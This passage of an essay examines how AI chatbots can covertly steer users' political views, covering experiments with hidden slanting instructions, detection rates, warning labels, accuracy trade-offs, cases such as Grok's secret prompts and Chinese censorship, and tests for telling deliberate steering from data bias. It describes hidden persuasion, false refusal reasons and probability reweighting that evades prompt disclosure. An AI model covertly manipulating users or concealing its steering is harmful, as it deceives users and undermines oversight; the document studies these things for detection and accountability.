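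A side experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a hidden slant can work fairly well once the user raises the subject. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved opinions about five times as far, in standardized units, as the hidden arguments on basic income, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

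### Who notices the slant?

Many users don't notice the slant. In the 2023 writing experiment, only 10 percent of people whose views matched the tool's said its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with the tool, 30 percent said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. People probably notice a slant less when they share it, which is a problem for anyone relying on users to report steering.

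In the budget experiment, 54 percent of people with a slanted chatbot said it was biased when the researchers asked, which is close to the half who would be right by guessing between yes and no. Those who spotted the bias moved about as far as those who didn't. However, the groups were small, and people may have spotted the bias because their chatbot pushed harder.

In the eight-week experiment, users of the slanted assistant were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, a difference of about 0.12 or 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that could discourage companies from manipulating users. But people trusted the slanted assistant about as much as the ordinary one and used it about as often, so an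 owner who cared a lot about an issue might easily accept such a small cost.

### People who disagree

Disagreeing with the assistant offers little protection against its influence. In the British experiment, people who initially disagreed with the statement moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants, partly because they had more room to move. In the writing experiment, however, people with opposing views accepted fewer of the tool's suggestions.

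People with strong opinions may be somewhat harder to sway. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation had, if anything, less effect on people far from the middle of the scale, though this result depended on the method of analysis. People also seldom have firm views on many of the topics tested, such as covenant marriage and basic income. The study of voters is the main exception, since most Americans had an opinion of Donald Trump by 2024.

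### Warnings and labels

Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. On a 100-point scale, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

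A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This group moved only 6.3 points. Requiring operators to disclose what they have told the assistant to do would therefore protect users better than requiring the label alone.

A general warning about AI bias can protect people about as well as a specific one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that AI models can have motives of their own and may present information in a "biased or selective way". Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the AI's effect on people's views by about 48 percent. Telling people which side the model would take didn't clearly add any protection. A general warning is also more practical because it doesn't require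 knowledge of a particular hidden instruction.

But warnings failed in the 2026 study of writing tools. Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, as saying that the team warned people before and after and that "nothing helped". This may be because people can argue with a chatbot, while a suggested phrase becomes part of their own text. Jakesch and colleagues proposed that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written. If so, a warning about the tool may come to mind too late, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

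Distrust can also keep people from accepting good information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT challenge views that most academic economists consider mistaken, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and instructed it to stay truthful. Some of the 2,144 American participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest version of this message reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28 percent, and people argued back more. Politicians who call a chatbot "woke" may therefore help their supporters resist manipulation but also make them less likely to accept accurate corrections.

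There is less evidence that knowing about AI helps. In the budget experiment, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were influenced less on one type of topic, but most other measures showed no clear effect. This knowledge wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about these people could explain the difference.

### Does more persuasive mean less accurate?

Often it does. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims that the models made and estimated what the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would do:

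| | Average | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The average conversation therefore contained about one inaccurate claim, while the most persuasive kind contained six or seven. The main reason seems to be that a model asked for many facts starts to run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

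The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make up information, and it became less accurate but no more persuasive. ChatGPT was persuasive on economics even when instructed to stay truthful. So an operator can steer users with true statements that all favour one side, and checking for falsehoods won't reliably reveal the slant.

### Do small effects add up?

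Sceptics argue that political persuasion is usually weak and that chatbots won't change this. Velez and colleagues compare the effect of their hidden instruction to that of campaign advertisements, which barely change what voters think of a candidate. Persuasion also tends to have larger effects in experiments than in real life. A company could push its users harder, but they would be more likely to notice and leave.

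Most people also rarely use chatbots for politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude. Users asked for a voting recommendation in only about one conversation in 10,000. The people who do discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most interested in politics, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

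A tiny effect on each person can still matter if enough people use the same assistant. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). If a hidden instruction changed the votes of 1 percent of 100 million users, it would change a million votes, which could decide a close election. In the same Anthropic figures, politics, public policy and social issues together come up in nearly 6 percent of conversations, so someone who uses Claude every day would discuss them fairly often.

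Some evidence also suggests that a lasting slant in other media can affect elections. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican after its launch in 1996. However, viewers chose to watch Fox for hours, and it covered politics constantly.

The figure of a million votes is very uncertain because the real effect could be zero or fade before election day. Competing assistants may also cancel out each other's influence. In the United States, Grok and OpenAI's model recommended opposite parties in Convovo's test. In China, every public chatbot has to follow the same political limits, so their influence is more likely to add up.

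The sceptics have the better evidence on assistants that insert politics into conversations about other subjects. They have much less evidence about people who regularly ask a slanted assistant about politics, because no experiment covered here followed such people for long.

### What the experiments leave out

Almost everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer, and even the users in the eight-week study were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Participants also knew they were taking part in research, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users or more willing to go along with the assistant. Most had only one short conversation.

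A bigger gap is that the experiments mainly tested arguments, while soft censorship, such as that found in Chinese models, often works by leaving facts out. No experiment seems to have removed important facts from an assistant's answers and measured what users then knew and believed. The budget experiment comes closest, because its slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the ordinary one but emphasized different things, such as public safety or help for vulnerable residents. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports a warning from David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, that arguments based on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

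The existing results may reveal little about omission. If a model persuades people by giving them many facts, an answer with few facts should persuade them less. But a censor may not need to persuade anyone. Someone who has never heard of a massacre and gets an answer that doesn't mention it will probably think the same of the government as before. A survey before and after the conversation would show no effect, even though the censorship had worked.

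An experiment on omission would have to compare people who received an incomplete answer with others who received the full one, and test their knowledge as well as their opinions. It would also be worth running in a country with a censored press. People in Britain or the United States can easily find a missing fact elsewhere, but people whose newspapers and search engine also omit it may never learn it.

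## How to tell deliberate steering from bias in the data

In the experiments on persuasion, researchers planted the slant themselves. With a real assistant, people usually notice the slant first and then have to work out where it came from. For some of the main cases this is well established, and for others it is mostly guesswork:

| Case | Who acted, and by what power | Stage | Hard or soft | What users could see | Time needed to reverse it | How it came to light |
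|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State media in training text | Governments that control the press, with no known order to AI companies | Pre-training | Soft | Nothing | Months, for a new training run | Researchers searched a public dataset and compared languages |
| China's approval rules | The regulator, by law, through the companies | Training text, post-training and filters | Both | Refusals, but not omissions | Minutes for a filter, much longer for the weights | Published rules and outside tests |
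| Grok, February 2025 | One employee with access to the prompt, according to xAI | System prompt | Soft | Nothing, unless they asked for the prompt | Minutes | A user asked for the prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unnamed person with access to the prompt | System prompt | Soft | Replies on the wrong subject | Minutes | Users complained on X |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI, after its owner had promised a change | System prompt and surrounding code | Soft | Most of the prompt | Hours | Posts on X, published prompts and a newspaper's test |
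| Google's image generator, 2024 | Google, as developer | Tuning that Google never fully described | Soft | Odd pictures | Quick to switch off, slower to repair | Users shared the pictures |
| Gemini on Modi, 2024 | Google, after a minister's public threat | Unknown, perhaps a prompt or filter | Unknown | The complaint, but not the change | Unknown | The minister's post and Google's reply |
| Grok's posts in Turkey | Courts, by law | Posts already published | Hard | Missing posts | Quick, except for posts X deleted | Officials and a group that tracks blocked sites |
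| Yandex's Alice | Yandex, under Russian law | Output filter, at least partly | Both | Answers that vanished | Minutes for the filter | Researchers asked in several languages |
| American models' refusals about repressive governments | Nobody identified | Probably post-training | Hard | A refusal, sometimes with a false reason | A new round of post-training | The Oversight Board's test |
| US federal rules | The president and agencies, as buyers and under consumer law | Any | No known change in answers | The rules | Nothing to reverse yet | Published documents |
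| A business customer's slanted prompt | The customer, within its contract | System prompt | Either | Usually nothing | Minutes | Rarely, for example through press reports |

Most of the reversal times are estimates based on the stage involved.

Where we know who changed the answers, a few people at one company or in one public office made the decision. Users couldn't tell the cause from the answer itself, even when something was obviously wrong with it. The table over-represents clumsy steering because it includes only cases that someone noticed.

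The cases differ most in the power behind them and in how long the effect lasts. China's regulator can suspend a service, whereas the Indian minister could only post on X, though that was enough. Operators can quickly undo a change to a prompt or to code. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts to a code update made at about 11 p.m. on July 7, 2025, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In its apology, quoted by The Post Millennial, xAI said the fault lasted 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. A slant in the weights lasts longer. The Psychological Defence Agency found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line, although it can disappear, as it did in the distilled model that Albergotti described. Possibly nobody chose the slant that comes from state media in the training text, and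 the same may be true of the American refusals.

### What 1,000 users would read

Suppose a city is arguing about a toll on its bridge. In the text that a model learns from, 50 percent of writers want a toll for everyone, 30 percent want one for lorries only and 20 percent want no toll. A thousand people each ask an assistant what the city should do, and each gets one recommendation:

| Model | Toll for everyone | Lorries only | No toll |
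|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the text | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Always gives the commonest view | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Has instructions to give only the third view | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The first two can be the same model with different settings for how the software picks from the model's probabilities. If it picks in proportion to them, the assistant's answers mirror the text. If it always picks the most probable option, everyone gets the most common view. *Six misconceptions about large language models* uses this point to dispute the idea that models must regress to "the average of the internet", since bland, uniform answers are partly a product choice. An operator who chooses the second setting may have no opinion about tolls, but whoever wrote the third model's instructions presumably had one or worked for someone who did.

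Only the mirror preserves the spread of views. Someone who asks it three times has an 84 percent chance of getting more than one recommendation (1 − 0.5³ − 0.3³ − 0.2³), compared with zero for either of the other models.

Mistakes also partly cancel out in a mixture. Suppose a toll for everyone would really raise 10 million a year, but its supporters estimate 12 million, the lorries-only camp 9 million and the opponents 6 million. If the mirror gives these estimates in proportion, its answers average 9.9 million (0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 6), which is almost right even though no single user gets the right figure. The most-common-view model's figure is 2 million too high for every user, and the steered model's is 4 million too low. Real errors rarely cancel this neatly, and they do so only if people make them independently. If thousands of pages are copied from one government script, they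 all contain the same mistake, and a mirror will repeat it.

The mirror's answers also carry some information about what people think. Suppose opinion reverses, to 20, 30 and 50 percent, and the developers retrain all three models on new text. The mirror then gives the three recommendations 200, 300 and 500 times, and the most-common-view model switches entirely to "no toll". The steered model answers as before, so nobody could learn from its answers that opinion in the city had changed.

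Mirroring would still be a bad rule for many questions. If 20 percent of writers believed that vaccines cause autism, an assistant shouldn't tell 200 of its 1,000 users that this is true. Steering it towards well-supported facts also makes its answers less varied, but it leaves users better off.

### Why answers alone can't settle the cause

After opinion reverses, the model that gives the most common view and the steered model give the same 1,000 answers, so repeating the question would never distinguish them.

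*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves a general version of this. For example, if the model gives the three recommendations probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the operator's software can multiply these by 0.1, 1/6 and 4.5 just before the model answers, which produces 5, 5 and 90 percent. Another company could train a model that gives 5, 5 and 90 percent without any adjustment, and users of the two products would see the same thing.

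The same trick works for any word. If P is the model's probability for a word and Q is the probability the operator wants, multiplying P by Q/P gives Q. The only condition is that the model must already give some probability to every word the operator wants, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

Shifting a model's word probabilities adds no words to the system prompt, so publishing the prompt wouldn't reveal it. Camargo doesn't claim that any company does this for political purposes, but watermarking software already does it so that a detector can recognize AI text later. To find the cause of a slant, testers therefore need to change one part of the system and keep the rest the same.

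### Before and after a change

Testers can ask the same questions repeatedly over time and look for a sudden change in the answers. They need many repetitions because a model's answers vary even when nothing has been changed. If the answers on one topic change on the day the operator edits the system prompt, and answers on unrelated topics don't, the edit is very probably the cause. If nobody knows what changed that day, the cause could also be a new version of the model or, for an assistant with web search, the news. This method won't detect a slant that has been there since the product's release.

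Some developers publish the version of a model from before post-training, so outsiders can compare it with the final one, as Bladon and Bent did with Qwen 2.5. They also tested invented countries to check whether Qwen's preference for China came only from recalling facts about real ones. The model rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest.

Even so, they can't tell whether Alibaba intended this preference or produced it by accident while training for something else, such as helpfulness. Such accidents seem to happen. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites research in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias.

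### With and without the prompt

Testers can also ask the same questions with and without the system prompt, as the New York Times did in the test of Grok that The Decoder describes. This comes close to a controlled experiment, because the testers choose the prompt themselves. But it requires access to the model without hidden instructions, which Convovo didn't have when it tested Grok in 2026.

If removing the prompt doesn't change the answers, the slant may be in the weights. When Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, the odds that it would judge China's actions more justified fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. So a prompt can weaken a slant it didn't cause, and an operator could use one to hide much of a model's bias.

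The test measures a prompt's effect, which may not be what the prompt's author intended. xAI's July 2025 instructions moved about a third of Grok's answers to the left, which was almost certainly not Musk's aim.

### The app against the weights

With an open-weights model, researchers can compare the official app with a copy they run themselves. Behavior that appears only in the app probably comes from its prompt, its search results or a filter. Naseh and colleagues found that a copy of DeepSeek's R1 still censored political answers, so the app's filters can't be the only cause.

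Comparing a model's written reasoning with its final answer can sometimes help distinguish deliberate steering from gaps in the training data. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's programming interface. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter blocked them. In other replies, sensitive terms appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final answer. Missing training text can't explain these omissions, because the model had just produced the information.

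This test doesn't work for closed models such as GPT and Claude. Even for open ones, outsiders can't be sure that the app runs the same weights as the published model. And if the censorship is in the weights, it could still come from either pre-training or post-training.

### One language against another

Suppose researchers ask a model about the government of Norland, an invented country with a controlled press. Its answers are favourable 70 percent of the time in Norlandic and 50 percent of the time in English. Part of this gap may come from the model being more polite about everything in Norlandic. To check, they also ask about control topics that Norland's government has no reason to influence, such as foreign football clubs.

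| Topic | Norlandic | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland's government | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Control topics | 52% | 50% | 2 points |

Subtracting the control gap leaves 18 points that are specific to the government. If each percentage came from 100 separate questions, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way, so even this result could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 6 points.

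Waight and colleagues also used control topics when they compared answers in Chinese and English. The same subtraction leaves 22.5 points in their human comparison.

A gap between languages, such as the 18 points for Norland, is often better evidence of inherited bias than of deliberate steering. A model that had merely learned from Norland's newspapers would show the same gap, whereas a company that ordered its model to praise Norland in every language might get 70 percent in both languages and no gap. Western models did worse on Taiwan in Chinese than in English, which Ko attributes to training text, though with ten questions few of the differences were clear. In Pan and Xu's study, refusals differed much more between Chinese and American models than between languages, which suggests deliberate steering by the companies. Neither pattern is proof, because state text can affect a model's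 answers in other languages and a company can censor its model in only one language.

Testing a second company's model helps separate steering from bias in the data. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared 1,200 answers from R1 with 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In Traditional Chinese, 29 of R1's answers and 19 of the OpenAI model's contained Chinese propaganda. In English, R1 had one such answer and OpenAI's model had two. OpenAI doesn't need approval from Beijing, so its model's 19 answers probably reflect the training text or the way the questions were worded. That leaves only R1's ten extra answers as possible signs of steering by DeepSeek, and a difference that small could be chance.

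The choice of control topics can change the result. Waight and colleagues found that several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, perhaps because China's press treats both governments kindly. Using those countries as controls would subtract part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses closer matches, pairing questions about Tiananmen, for example, with questions about Kent State University, where American soldiers shot four students dead in 1970. Far more people died in Beijing, but the two events are much better matched than a government and a football club. In 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its parallel.

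The before-and-after test can show whether post-training widens a language gap. Bladon and Bent ran this test and found no clear average difference between the gaps before and after, although their title includes the word "amplified". Waight and colleagues point out that a company could also hide the gap by internally translating every question into one language. Speakers of every language would then get the same answer, including any slant it had.

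### What would show intent

None of these tests shows what anyone intended. Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, which a self-interested owner might want it to do, but the prompt that The Decoder described didn't tell it to.

Showing that steering was deliberate requires documents or witnesses, such as the text of an instruction, the guidelines for raters, a letter from a ministry or an employee's account. Grok's instruction of February 2025 is unusually good evidence because it named Musk and Trump, which could not have happened by accident. But it doesn't show who wanted it there, and the public has only xAI's account, which Nolan reported.

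### Isn't all post-training steering?

A sceptic could reject the distinction, since every developer steers its model in post-training and no real assistant is the mirror in the toll example. *Six misconceptions about large language models* supports part of this argument, explaining that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it isn't a removable filter over a neutral core. In the sceptic's view, Grok's secret instruction differs from OpenAI's published rules only in degree.

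The sceptic is right that there is no sharp line, but the differences of degree are large. If a developer tells a chatbot to describe the main positions on a disputed question, the sources determine the content of those positions, and the developer can apply the same rule to friends and opponents. In the toll example, this rule would give every user all three views. An instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk of spreading misinformation decides the content in advance to benefit one man.

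One useful check is to swap the names in an instruction and ask whether the company would still have written it. It's hard to imagine xAI telling its chatbot to ignore criticism of OpenAI's chief executive. The check doesn't work on an instruction that names nobody, such as one to distrust the media, though its author may still know which way it will push the answers.

### Disclosure, purpose and the user's interest

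Disclosure is the easiest criterion to apply because nobody has to decide which political answer is correct. It is also practical, since the notices the Oversight Board wants from AI companies resemble those it recommended for removed social media posts. Meta adopted that recommendation in 2024, and its notices can tell users that a government asked for the removal.

But disclosure alone doesn't justify steering. China publishes its rules for chatbots, and someone in Beijing who has read them still can't get a full answer about Tiananmen.

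Purpose matters when we judge the people responsible, but it's a poor test of the product because outsiders can rarely establish it and can infer little about the result from it. Google had a reasonable aim when it adjusted its image generator, and perhaps nobody at xAI intended Grok 4's searches.

Whether steering serves the user's interest is harder to judge than whether it was disclosed, but it is more directly related to the harm. The test is whether users would accept the change if they knew about it. Airline passengers probably would accept an assistant that only discusses flights. Someone who asks what happened at Tiananmen and reads about the square's monuments doesn't get the information they asked for. The test needs an exception for harm to other people, since someone who wants to make a nerve agent would certainly object to a refusal. Governments will try to use that exception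 too, so they should have to show which people an honest answer would harm, and damage to their own reputation shouldn't count.

Many cases can be settled by asking whether the developer disclosed the steering and whether it serves users. Grok's February instruction fails both tests, whatever its author's reasons. TildeOpen's developer disclosed the removal of Russian propaganda sites, and users probably lose little from it. Gemini's limits on election questions are harder to judge. Google announced them in advance, but they block good answers to voters as well as bad ones.
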